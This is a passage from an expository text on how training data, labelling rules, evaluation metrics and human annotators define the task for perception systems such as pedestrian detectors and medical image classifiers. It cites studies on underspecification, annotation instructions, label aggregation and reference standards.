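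How many examples are enough to find a member again depends on the candidates. A candidate whose error rate exceeds ε agrees with a random example with a probability below 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If there are K candidates, the probability that any such bad candidate fits all m examples is below K·e^(−εm). It is therefore no more than a chosen small number δ if

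m ≥ (ln K + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Suppose the candidates are all the programs that fit into 1,000 bits, so K is 2^1000, and let ε be 1% and δ be 5%. About 69,600 examples are enough, slightly fewer than MNIST contains. For a network with 25 million weights of 32 bits each, the same formula gives about 55 billion examples.

The formula covers the worst case. In practice, networks of that size often reach low error rates with far fewer images, so training must favour some of the candidates over others. Developers can estimate a finished network's error rate from new labelled images without knowing why training favours those candidates, and however many candidates there were.

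Such an estimate is valid only for the distribution from which the images came. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this condition as a contract that training and test examples share one distribution, and it lists several ways actual use can break it. The mix of inputs may change while the right answer for each stays the same, some classes may become more common, or the right answers may change. No one can write down the distribution of all the images a car's camera will record, so in practice a procedure for collecting images stands in for P, just as annotators stand in for f*.

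The definition also leaves open where the errors fall. If a detector will only ever receive 10,000 different images, all equally likely, a tolerance of 1% allows it to be wrong on any 100 of them, and there are more than 10^241 ways to choose those 100. A detector that misses people who are far away and barely visible can be acceptable, but so can one that misses every child close to the bumper, as long as there are no more than 100 such images.

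Engineers can reduce this freedom by setting a separate tolerance for each condition a:

P(g(x) ≠ f*(x) | a) ≤ ε_a.

Kuwajima and colleagues set targets of this form for different kinds of weather and times of day. They suggest that mistakes about pedestrians may matter most in a city street by day, and mistakes about vehicles on a motorway at night. But errors can still cluster within a condition, for instance on children by day. Each further division also needs its own labelled images, and dividing until every image is its own condition would again require the impossible table.

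### Fifty networks from one dataset

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) tested whether functions that look equally acceptable on a test set behave differently elsewhere. It calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many functions that perform about equally well on held-back data from the same source as the training data. If those functions behave differently in other conditions, the test set gives developers no reason to choose one over another.

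A simple model of an epidemic shows how this can happen. Suppose that each infected person infects β others a day at first and stays infectious for D days. Early on, the number of infections grows at the rate β − 1/D, so early data can be used to estimate only this difference. The rate is 0.25 a day both when β = 0.35 and D = 10 and when β = 2.25 and D = 0.5. Like green and grue, the two models fit everything observed so far, but the first epidemic peaks with about 36% of the population infected at once and the second with about 0.6%.

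For images, the group trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, then a standard network, on the photograph collection ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. The group also took BiT, a stronger network already trained on a much larger collection, and finished its training on ImageNet 30 times. It then stress-tested all the networks on artificially degraded versions of the test images and on ObjectNet, a separate collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation between networks, both in percentage points.

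| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 networks) | BiT (30 networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 networks scored almost the same on ordinary images, but the differences between them were more than twenty times as large on pixelated images. A network's score on ordinary images gave little indication of its score on pixelated ones.

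Most of the loss, though, was common to all of the networks. Pixelation lowered the accuracy of the ResNet-50 networks by about 56 points on average, while the standard deviation between them was only 2.4 points. Even the best seed would not have produced a network that copes with pixelated images. D'Amour and colleagues reasonably reply that changing the seed explores only a small part of the functions that fit, so the variation they found is a conservative indication of how much the data leave undetermined. The experiment clearly shows that the data do not determine behaviour on degraded images, but it doesn't show that the same training procedure could have found a better function.

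The networks also made different errors on ordinary images, despite nearly identical accuracy. Two ResNet-50 networks gave different answers on an average of 16% of the ImageNet test images and 51% of ObjectNet. For BiT, the figures were 6% and 25%. By Weyuker's criterion, ImageNet fails as a specification even with a fixed learning procedure, because the procedure produces a different function each time.

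Medical imaging provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The researchers trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, again varying only the random starting weights. The networks' performance varied more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set, and chance would rarely produce so large a difference (p = 0.007). Ten networks for skin conditions also differed in accuracy when tested on patients grouped by skin type. The variation seemed larger than chance would explain in only one group, which had 798 images (p = 0.03), and the researchers call this analysis exploratory.

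Underspecification is different from having a dataset on which the wrong function scores best. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks helped to predict the labels, so a network had to use them to get the best score on those images. In an underspecified task, a good function scores as well as a bad one, and something other than the data determines which one the network learns.

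Teney and colleagues built a dataset in which the rival functions are known. Each image has four tiles, which show a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In the training images, all four tiles indicate the same label, so at least four functions fit the labels equally well. Ordinary training produced a network that relied on the handwritten digit. It was almost perfect when only that tile matched the label, and no better than guessing when only one of the others did. The group then trained eight networks together, penalising them for relying on the same features. After further training and combination, the best networks for the four tiles reached 99.9%, 92.3%, 80.8% and 68.5% accuracy, almost exactly what training directly on each tile achieved. The training images therefore supported all four functions, and ordinary training produced the easiest one without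 any instruction from the developers.

Later work looks for information to add to the examples. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) studies how adding clinicians' experience to prostate cancer models affects them at different degrees of underspecification. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) studies adapting models after training, when they receive new inputs.

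Labels from the place where a network will be used can also help. Teney and colleagues also trained networks to classify microscope images of tissue as tumour or normal, and tested them on images from hospitals not seen in training. On the final test hospital, ordinary training reached 68.4% accuracy, and the best network from their method reached 82.5%. They used labels from the test hospital to pick this network, because accuracy on the original hospitals did not show which network was best. They did not need many labels, since in a few repeated experiments, accuracy on 1% of the hospital's images, fewer than 1,000, predicted accuracy on the rest almost perfectly.

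## How class lists, labelling instructions and metrics define the task

Before annotators label a dataset's first image, someone has to choose the classes, write rules for doubtful cases and decide how to score a detector's output. Unlike the labels, these decisions also apply to images nobody has collected yet, so they define parts of the task that the labelled examples do not.

### Choosing what to mark

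The makers of a street dataset start with a list of classes. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) reports that nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, has 23 classes. For *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018), annotators marked only pedestrians and riders. It lists wheelchairs as ridden vehicles, alongside bicycles and scooters, so a wheelchair user counts as a rider, not a pedestrian. Depictions of people, such as those in shop windows, have a separate class. Both cases caused trouble for the written definitions of "pedestrian", and the dataset's makers settled them by assigning each to a class.

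The makers then have to decide whether a cyclist is one object or two, how to draw a box around a partly hidden object, and what to leave out. The table compares nuScenes and EuroCity Persons with the dashcam videos of *D²-City* (2019) and the robotaxi data described on Waymo's *Perception* page. The nuScenes rule for cyclists comes from its annotation guidelines, which *AutoExpert* (Ma, Hua and Kong, 2025) reproduces in part.

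| Dataset | A person riding a bicycle | Partly hidden objects | Left out or ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | One "bicycle", including the rider | 3D box with a visibility rating | Boxes with no laser or radar points inside |
| Waymo | One "cyclist" | Camera box covers only the visible parts | "No label zones", such as the far side of a highway |
| EuroCity Persons | Two boxes, for rider and vehicle | Box covers the full extent | People under 20 pixels, doubtful cases, inseparable groups |
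| D²-City | Two boxes that share a group number | Box has an "occluded" tag | Objects of 25 pixels or fewer, fully hidden objects |

All of these rules are defensible, but they define different target functions. One cyclist in a photograph gets one box under the nuScenes rules and two under those of D²-City. The size limits also determine how far away a person can be before the dataset no longer requires a detector to find them. If the 20-pixel limit refers to height, and the camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall falls below the limit beyond 170 metres.

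Sensors also influence the labelling rules. The points in the laser scans of *SemanticKITTI* (2019) are too sparse to separate a rider from a bicycle, so annotators label the bicycle as a "bicyclist" if somebody is riding it or just standing nearby. The nuScenes boxes rely on laser and radar, so some contain objects that the camera can't see. Fong and colleagues acknowledge that this unfairly penalises detectors that use only cameras. Such a detector can't always give the right answer, because the correct output can depend on information that isn't in the camera image.

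### When two boxes match

Detectors almost never reproduce an annotator's box exactly, so the makers also need a rule for when two boxes match. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that boxes A and B share divided by the total area they cover:

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B).

Intersection over union (IoU) ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical ones. A prediction counts as correct if its IoU with a reference box reaches a threshold, often 0.5 or 0.7.

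Suppose a pedestrian is 50 pixels wide and 150 tall, but a parked car hides the lowest 60 rows. Under the EuroCity Persons rule, the reference box covers the whole pedestrian and has an area of 50 × 150 = 7,500 pixels. A detector that has learned Waymo's rule draws a box around the visible part only, with an area of 50 × 90 = 4,500 pixels. This box lies inside the reference box, so the intersection is 4,500, the union is 7,500 and the IoU is 0.6. The box counts as a correct detection at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.7 it counts as a false alarm and the pedestrian as missed, even though the box is exactly right under Waymo's rule.

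For small objects, a strict IoU threshold can require more precision than the labels have. EuroCity Persons annotators had to place each side of a box to within two pixels. Suppose a person is 8 pixels wide and 20 tall, and the annotator draws every side two pixels too far out. The reference box then measures 12 by 24 pixels, and a perfect prediction has an IoU of 160/288, or 0.56. For a person ten times as wide and tall, the same two-pixel error gives an IoU of 0.93.

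Most benchmarks then combine the matches into one number. Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that match an object, and recall is the share of objects it finds. Including boxes the detector is less confident about usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off, and mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of average precision over all classes, given here on a scale from 0 to 100.

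Fong and colleagues object that IoU mixes errors of position, size and orientation. The nuScenes score instead matches boxes by how far apart they are on the ground, with thresholds from 0.5 to 4 metres, and measures errors in position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes separately. The choice of score can also change which kind of sensor ranks higher. Fong and colleagues mention a newer score with more tolerance for errors in distance, under which single-camera detectors can beat laser-based ones.

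Reporting conventions can also narrow the task. KITTI, an older street dataset, sorts objects into three levels of difficulty and has no overall score, so most papers compare only their results for cars at the middle level. Fong and colleagues complain that this ignores a large part of the data.

Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025), in *Roboflow100-VL*, found that the wording of the prompt also affects a model's score. On 13 detection datasets, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41.9 mAP when the prompt named only the classes present in each image, but 33.7 when it named all the classes. The shorter list gave the model fewer chances for false alarms.

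In learning theory, error tolerances were defined on the assumption that anyone could tell whether a function's output differs from the correct one. For bounding boxes, this depends on the rule for matching predicted boxes to labelled ones. Raising the overlap threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 changes which detectors are acceptable, even though the labels stay the same.

### Instructions for annotators

The rules about classes and boxes usually go into a document for annotators, which some companies and researchers already call a specification. *Annotation Instructions*, a help page from Kognic, a company that labels driving data, defines an instruction as "a specification of what you want to be annotated" and gives the example of a rule that boxes around cars should leave out the side mirrors. *Mixed Signals* (2025), which presents a road dataset, includes its instructions under the title "Spec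 Document".

Calling a labelled dataset a specification is partly justified, because its labelling rules are the closest thing most perception systems have to a written specification. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) labels only the front of a traffic sign as "traffic sign" and puts the back in a class called "static". *InfraParis* (2023) counts a backpack as part of the person carrying it, but not a trolley that touches the ground. Such rules apply to every image, and a reviewer can use them to show that a label is wrong.

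The rules don't solve the grounding problem, though. Where a rule is unclear, annotators interpret it in their own way, and the labels can then depart from the rules. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) found reflections on cars and figures on posters among the distant groups of people in EuroCity Persons, even though that dataset has a separate class for depictions.

Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, tested how much the document itself affects the labels. They wrote three sets of instructions for outlining medical instruments in surgical images:

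- a minimal text;
- an extended text with more detail, counterexamples and unusual cases;
- the extended text with pictures.

The annotators were 156 people from four labelling companies and 708 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They annotated 14,040 images, a third with each set of instructions. The researchers compared their outlines with high-quality reference annotations using the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. They counted a score of zero as a severe error.

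The extended text made no significant difference. Adding pictures to it reduced severe errors by 13.6% to 52.3% at all four companies and among the crowdworkers. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of a severe error with pictures were 0.37 times the odds with the minimal text (credible interval 0.28 to 0.50). The pictures helped mainly with difficult images, such as those with poor lighting or crossing instruments. Once annotators had found an instrument, the pictures didn't make their outlines significantly more accurate.

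The choice of annotator made an even bigger difference. Under the same conditions, a professional's odds of making a severe error were 0.09 times a crowdworker's. The experiment covered only one task and didn't test pictures with the minimal text, so the long text may have been unnecessary. It is still good evidence that the written rules did not define the task by themselves, because the labels also depended on example images and the annotators' skill.

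The group also surveyed 298 professional annotators, who named poor instructions as the main cause of problems in their work, ahead of lapses in concentration (50%) and poor input data (45%). People who use a dataset often can't judge its instructions. MICCAI, the largest international society for medical image computing, asks the organisers of its competitions to report their labelling instructions, but 76% of the competitions registered over two years reported none.

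### One proposed label at a time

The question that annotators answer also affects what a label means. Each image in ImageNet has one of 1,000 labels, which suggests that somebody looked at the image and picked the best of the 1,000. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, describe a different procedure:

1. The makers took classes from WordNet, a database of English words, and entered their names into search engines. Every image that a search returned received the class as its proposed label.
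2. Mechanical Turk workers saw a grid of these images with a description of the class, and selected all images that contained such an object. The instructions told them to ignore clutter and anything covering part of the object.
3. The makers kept the images that a convincing majority of workers had selected.

The workers never chose between classes and didn't know what the other classes were. ImageNet includes 24 breeds of terrier, and a worker asked about only one of them may well accept a similar breed. The workers could therefore miss the search engine's mistakes.

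Tsipras and colleagues had new annotators choose between plausible labels for 10,000 ImageNet images. They found that 2,156 images contained objects from more than one class. In 650 of these, most annotators thought the main object was not the labelled one. An image labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, may show a military uniform more prominently. Networks still predicted the official label for such images much more often than chance, probably because they had learned which objects tend to be labelled in ImageNet.

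The usual score makes the mismatch worse because it accepts only one object's class as correct, although the workers confirmed only that the image contains that object. By this score, the networks were about 10 percentage points less accurate on images with several objects. The difference almost disappeared when Tsipras and colleagues accepted the label of any object in the image.

### Annotation specifications in the car industry

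Carmakers get much of their perception software and labelled data from other firms, so they have good reason to put their requirements in writing. In *Automotive Perception Software Development*, Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 people from three carmakers, a supplier and an annotation company. They report that companies often don't set clear requirements for annotation. Customers ask for systems that never miss a pedestrian, but the guidelines may not tell annotators who are unsure about an object whether to guess or mark it as unclear.

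One interviewee said that hundreds of annotators had interpreted the specifications differently, so the same type of object had one class in one image and another class in the next. The interviewee considered this a bigger problem than boxes that are two pixels off. In a later workshop, consistency received 16% of the 31 votes on annotation problems, the largest share, and pixel precision received none. That is only about five votes, but it fits what the interviewees said.

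Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, later held 19 interviews with 20 experts from companies and research institutes in Europe. They sorted the problems into 18 types, grouped under completeness, accuracy and consistency. Several concern the instructions:

- **Ambiguous instructions.** One project's guidelines did not strictly define which pedestrians were "relevant", so annotators decided differently. Another expert wanted simpler guidelines, because annotators shouldn't have to read 140 pages.
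- **Unsuitable level of detail.** One team used a list of classes from the United States that had no trams.
- **Lost information.** A carmaker's requirements pass through several firms and can reach the annotators incomplete or altered.
- **No knowledge of the purpose.** Annotators often don't know what the labels are for, and some say they could do better if they did.

Knowing what the data is for can settle cases that the rules leave open. One of Saeeda and colleagues' experts warned against drawing objects too small, because this causes problems in collision avoidance. A parked van's side mirrors matter when a car has to squeeze past but not when vehicles are being counted, so an annotator who doesn't know the data's purpose can't work out whether to include them. Writing down every such case makes the instructions longer, and the surgical experiment gives little reason to expect that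 more text alone will help.

These interviews show that the problems are familiar to experts, but not how often they occur or how much harm they do. Saeeda and colleagues kept only the problems that came up more than three times. The two studies aren't fully independent, since they share an author and each has a co-author from Kognic, which sells annotation services.

### Giving the instructions to a model

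Vision-language models accept both images and text, so engineers can give them the labelling instructions directly. If the models followed those instructions reliably, engineers could change the definition of "bicycle" by editing a sentence instead of relabelling thousands of images, and the instructions would be much closer to a real specification.

Robicheaux and colleagues tested this on 100 datasets from fields such as medicine, industry and sport, choosing classes that are hard to recognise from their names alone. With instructions instead of class names, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL improved from 5.4 to 7.4 mAP, but Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 13.3 to 6.1. GroundingDINO, a specialised detector, reached 33.3 after training on about ten labelled examples of each class. Few datasets publish their instructions, so the researchers had GPT-4o draft most of the text and corrected it by hand. They acknowledge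 the text may lack the nuances of real instructions.

*DetPO* (Gare, Peri and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on 20 of the datasets with newer models. The table shows its results in mAP.

| Model | Class names | Names and instructions | Names, instructions and example images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (72B) | 7.1 | 10.4 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3-VL (30B) | 10.7 | 11.9 | 9.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.9 | 23.0 | 23.9 |

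Instructions helped all three models, though Gemini 3 Pro gained only about one point. Example images, which had greatly helped human annotators, helped only Gemini 3 Pro. The models are improving quickly, however. On the same 20 datasets, Robicheaux and colleagues had found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 15.5 to 6.8 when they gave it instructions instead of class names.

Gare and colleagues got better results by having the model rewrite the instructions. The model describes a class, looks for it in a few labelled images, and then narrows or broadens the description based on its false alarms and misses. In a volleyball dataset, it learned to distinguish serves from attacks by whether the action took place behind the service line or at the net. With such descriptions and better confidence estimates, Gemini 3 Pro reached about 26 mAP and Qwen3-VL 21.6. A fine-tuned GroundingDINO still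 led with 33.4. The gap was largest on medical images, where GroundingDINO scored 23.3 and Gemini 3 Pro 3.9.

Ma and colleagues used the real nuScenes guidelines, which describe each class in words and a few pictures but contain no 3D boxes. Their system had to produce 3D boxes in laser scans. A language model suggested alternative names for each class, and they kept the names that worked best on labelled images. They then trained a detector on four to eight images per class and fitted boxes to the laser points. Their improvements raised the score from 12.1 to 25.4 mAP, a large gain but still far from enough to replace annotators.

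Both methods fit the text to the labels. Gare and colleagues' procedure changes a description when it disagrees with the labels, and Ma and colleagues choose class names by how well the names reproduce the labels. This is a sensible way to get a higher score, but it uses the text to predict the labels rather than to judge whether they are correct.

If a model followed instructions much better, the written instructions would define more of the task, but engineers would still rely on what the model had learned from examples about words such as "rider". They would also need people to check whether its boxes matched what they meant by the instructions.

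## Are human annotators the right reference?

A team that lets people decide whether a detector's boxes are right has made those people its reference standard, the authority whose verdict counts as correct. Whether that is a good choice depends on what "the human label is correct" means. Engineers use the phrase in three senses:

- In the constitutive sense, an image belongs to a category because competent people say it does, and there is no further fact for them to get wrong.
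- In the evidential sense, the fact holds whatever anyone thinks, and annotators are imperfect instruments for measuring it.
- In the baseline sense, human performance is the minimum that a system has to reach, even if people are often wrong.

Human annotators are the reference for cartoon faces in the constitutive sense. Two dots and a curve inside a circle are a face because people see one, so no measurement of the drawing could show that everybody was mistaken. One annotator can still be wrong, but only if their label differs from what people generally see. Treating human performance as a baseline to beat makes little sense here, since a detector that found faces where nobody sees any would not be better than people.

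By contrast, whether a patient has a tumour does not depend on what annotators say. If five radiologists call a scan clear, the patient may still have cancer. Their labels are evidence about the tissue. Radiologists' performance can also serve as a baseline, and a hospital might sensibly refuse any software that finds fewer tumours than its staff.

A distant object on a motorway, perhaps six dark pixels in the image, may be a shredded tyre or a shadow. An annotator's guess is again only evidence, because driving up to the spot would settle the question. People do decide whether a shredded tyre counts as "debris", but that decision doesn't settle whether the pixels show a tyre. As a baseline, a car might have to recognise the object from as far away as an attentive driver could.

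For a pedestrian in fog, all three senses apply, but to different questions. People decide what counts as a pedestrian. Whether somebody is standing in the fog is a physical fact. The distance at which the car must detect them is a performance requirement, and one option is the distance at which a careful driver would notice them.

Huang and colleagues define f* as the class a human would assign, which makes human judgment constitutive of the correct answer for every image. By that definition, if everyone who looks at a foggy frame sees an empty road, "no pedestrian" is the correct output, and the detector may count as perfect even if the car hits a pedestrian hidden by the fog. For a system that can injure people, it is safer to treat labels as evidence about the scene.

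### Majority votes and shared mistakes

If labels are evidence, asking more annotators should provide more of it. Suppose that three people answer a two-class question, such as whether an image shows a pedestrian, and that each is right 90% of the time. The majority is wrong if at least two of them are. If their mistakes are independent, the probability of this is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028,

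so voting cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. If all three fail on the same images, voting achieves nothing and the majority is wrong in 10% of cases. It can even do harm. If mistakes always come in pairs, with exactly two of the three annotators wrong, the 30 individual mistakes per 100 images produce 15 wrong majorities.

Agreement between annotators is a poor guide to which of these situations applies. If the annotators make mistakes independently, any two of them agree on 82% of the images (0.9² + 0.1²). If they all mislabel the same images, they agree on 100%, so the panel with the worse labels looks more reliable.

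Annotators' mistakes are rarely independent, because fog, glare and low resolution affect everyone who looks at the image. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) point out in *Learning From Crowds* that radiologists' answers are also correlated in easy cases, since almost all of them recognise an advanced cancer.

### Estimating who is reliable

A majority vote also gives everyone the same weight, so two novices can outvote an expert. Weighting votes by skill requires each annotator's error rate, and measuring that seems to require the true answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate the error rates and the true answers together. Dawid and Skene were studying errors in patients' records, but their model has since become a standard way to combine labels.

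The model assumes that image i has a true class k, which nobody observes, and that class k occurs with frequency π(k). Annotator j has a table of probabilities θⱼ(k, l), the chance of answering l when the truth is k. If yᵢⱼ is the answer that annotator j gave for image i, the likelihood of all the answers is

L = ∏ᵢ Σₖ π(k) ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ).

For each possible true class of an image, the formula multiplies the class's frequency by the probability of each annotator's answer given that class. It adds these products over the classes, then multiplies the totals across images. Multiplying across annotators is valid only if their answers are independent once the true class is known. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this a simplified version of reality that has nevertheless proved very useful.

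The software looks for the values of π and θ that make L as large as possible:

1. For each image, it takes the share of annotators who chose a class as the probability of that class.
2. It treats these probabilities as the truth and estimates every annotator's error rates, along with the frequency of each class.
3. It uses the error rates to recalculate the probabilities for each image, and returns to step 2 until the numbers settle.

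Suppose the model estimates that an expert annotator is 95% reliable and two others are 60% reliable, on a question where both answers are equally common. The expert says "tumour" and the others say "no tumour". The odds in favour of a tumour are (0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4) to (0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6), or about 8.4 to 1, so the model assigns the expert's answer a probability of 89%.

The procedure works only if annotators are mostly right. In a two-class problem, swapping the classes and treating every good annotator as consistently wrong gives exactly the same likelihood. Starting from the vote helps the software find the solution that treats good annotators as good.

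Raykar and colleagues tested a version of the model that trains a classifier at the same time. They used 2,115 mammogram regions that biopsies had shown to be cancerous or harmless, and simulated labels from two expert radiologists and three novices. They scored the combined labels by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless region. The model reached 0.991 and the majority vote 0.962. With one expert and seven novices, the gap widened, with the model at 0.967 and the majority vote at 0.872.

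With four real radiologists and 75 breast lesions, the gap nearly vanished, at 0.944 for the model against 0.937 for the vote. The sample is small, and the four may have been similarly skilled. The simulated radiologists were also set up to make errors independently, which real ones don't. The model rated 86% of the cancers as suspicious or worse, compared with 71% for the vote, so even the better way of combining the four opinions did not flag one cancer in seven.

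Later models also account for the difficulty of each image. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes one of them, GLAD, which sets the probability of a correct answer at 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the annotator's ability and β is how easy the image is. An annotator with an ability of 2.2 is right 90% of the time on an image with β = 1, but only 55% of the time on one with β = 0.1. Such a model can identify a hard image when annotators' answers are scattered, but not when they all make the same mistake, because their answers then look just like those for an easy image.

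### Keeping the disagreement

Both methods usually end by picking one class and discarding the disagreement. A soft label keeps the disagreement as a probability distribution over the classes. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduces the best-known collection of soft labels, CIFAR-10H, which covers the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels and belongs to one of ten classes, such as cat, dog, ship and truck. Peterson and colleagues chose these low-resolution images partly because people rarely disagree about sharp photographs.

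Each Mechanical Turk participant assigned each of 200 images to one of the ten classes. Removing 14 people who failed attention checks left 511,400 answers, about 51 per image. For most images, the answers were nearly unanimous. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) used these answers to score the uncertainty of each official label, and more than 80% of the images scored below 0.1. Networks were more likely to misclassify images with more uncertain labels.

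Peterson and colleagues then trained eight kinds of network on the human answers instead of the official labels. The training minimises

−Σ_c p_hum(c | x) log p_net(c | x),

where p_hum is the share of people who chose class c for image x and p_net is the network's probability. The sum is smallest when the two distributions match, so an image that divides people 60 to 40 should divide the network in the same way. Average accuracy on other CIFAR-10 images rose only from 83.5% to 84.5%. On a harder set, with zebras standing in for horses and gazelles for deer, it rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. The larger benefit was in confidence, since the networks became much less sure of their wrong answers and only slightly less sure of their right ones.

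A soft label describes people's answers well, but it is a less reliable estimate of how probable each class is, given the image. Peterson and colleagues treat the shares as estimates of these probabilities. However, participants choose their best guess, and the spread of those guesses need not match the real uncertainty. Suppose that a blurred picture is a cat with a probability of 60% and a dog otherwise, and that every participant judges this correctly. Anyone who wants to be right will click "cat", so the soft label will be 100% cat.

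People also disagree for reasons other than doubt. Seca asks what a network should report for a picture of a bucket of oranges. Annotators might split evenly between "bucket" and "oranges" although all of them can see both. The resulting soft label would look the same as one from a 50–50 split between "cat" and "dog", where half the annotators are wrong unless the picture contains both animals.

### Time, hindsight and other sensors

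An annotator and a perception system rarely have the same information. If a camera records 30 frames a second, the network has about 33 milliseconds to process each one. An annotator may study one frame for a minute and enlarge a dark corner. But an annotator looking at a still image can't see movement, which is often what makes a person noticeable at dusk.

Annotators who label video can also look ahead. If a child steps out from behind a van in frame 40, an annotator can go back and mark the child in frame 10, where only a shoe is visible. The label correctly describes the street, and anyone assessing the whole car should want it. But it may be impossible for the camera software to detect the child in that frame, as with the nuScenes boxes around objects that the camera can't see. If a dataset separately records whether an object is present and how much of it is visible, as nuScenes partly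 does with its visibility rating, testers can assess both the whole car and the camera software.

The difference also matters when the reference is a baseline. An annotator has a zoom tool and no time limit, unlike a driver. A network that makes more mistakes than annotators might still notice hazards sooner than a driver would, and one that matches annotators on still images might be worse than a driver who sees things move.

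Labels made from one sensor's data can be wrong for another sensor. Radar detects objects by the radio waves they reflect, and it works in fog too thick for a camera. If annotators mark people in the camera images and engineers copy the marks to the radar data, a person hidden by the fog has no mark. If a radar system detects this person, the detection counts as a false alarm. Training on such labels teaches the system to ignore people in fog, although working in fog is a main reason for fitting radar. The error comes from treating the camera image as the truth when it is only one measurement of the street.

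### When a biopsy or follow-up overrules the reader

Doctors can often check a reading against other evidence, such as a tissue sample, a better scan or the patient's later health. Even then, the same image may have several reference standards. The trade report *Commercial AI Varies in Lung Cancer Detection* describes a test of seven commercial systems on chest X-rays. Radiologists had reported lung tumours on 2.2% of the X-rays. Medical teams confirmed lung cancer in 1.6% of the patients, and in 1.4% the tumour was visible on the X-ray in retrospect. A system that agreed perfectly with the radiologists would therefore have raised many false alarms by the other two standards.

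Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, measured how much such a choice matters. They collected about 46,000 breast screening examinations from three Swedish regions, with the radiologists' original decisions and later cancer diagnoses. An examination counted as a cancer case if a diagnosis followed within a set period. They varied only this period and calculated the radiologists' sensitivity (the share of cancer cases flagged).

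| Follow-up period | Radiologists' sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 93% |
| 24 months | 73% |
| 36 months | 54% |
| 48 months | 33% |

The radiologists' decisions were the same in every row. A woman they call back usually gets her diagnosis soon afterwards. If they overlook a tumour, it comes to light later, through symptoms or at the next screening about two years on. With a short follow-up, many of the cancers they missed are labelled healthy, so the labels used to judge the radiologists depend partly on their own decisions.

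The length of follow-up also determined how three commercial AI systems compared with the radiologists. The radiologists did better than all three with 12 or 24 months of follow-up, but the systems matched them at 36 months. Schurz and colleagues conclude that earlier studies with short follow-up favoured the radiologists, and that 36 months is the shortest period without this bias. The first conclusion is convincing. The second is less convincing, because equal scores don't show that the comparison is fair. Longer follow-up also counts some tumours that didn't exist on the day of the examination, so a sensitivity of 33% doesn't mean that radiologists overlooked two visible tumours in three.

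Using a better scan as the reference brings back the problem of hindsight. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) tested a system on chest X-rays from 940 patients who had also had a CT scan, which shows the chest in three dimensions. CT reveals small nodules that an X-ray can't show, and counting these as misses would penalise the system for the limits of the X-ray. The study therefore counted a finding only if CT confirmed it and readers judged it visible on the X-ray. By this standard, the system found 77% of nodules and masses. The compromise is reasonable, but it makes human judgement part of the reference again, and the study didn't measure how consistently readers judged visibility.

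Some conditions have no physical test, so a panel has to serve as the reference. *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, a study of prolonged seizures in recordings of brain activity, compared each of seven reviewers with the majority vote of all seven. Their sensitivities ranged from 12.5% to 100%. Leaving one reviewer's vote out of the majority lowered that reviewer's sensitivity from 75% to 60% and raised the software's from 87.5% to 100%. The full majority had found only eight cases, so a single vote could change the scores considerably.

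Software can also learn the habits of one annotator. *Freely Available, Fully Automated AI-Based Analysis of Primary Tumour and Metastases* tested a network that marks suspected prostate cancer on whole-body scans. For tumours in bone, its sensitivity averaged 62% across the reference readers, but was 89% against the reader whose marks had trained it. A developer who tested the network against this reader alone would have overestimated how well it agrees with other doctors.

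Readers of such studies can't always tell which standard the researchers used. Duncan, Kidd and colleagues (2025), in *Reference standard methodology in the clinical evaluation of AI chest X-ray algorithms*, found that 37% of the studies they reviewed didn't fully report their reference standard. Raykar and colleagues mention that even a physical test such as a biopsy sometimes can't establish whether a growth is cancer.

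### Grading a system that beats its graders

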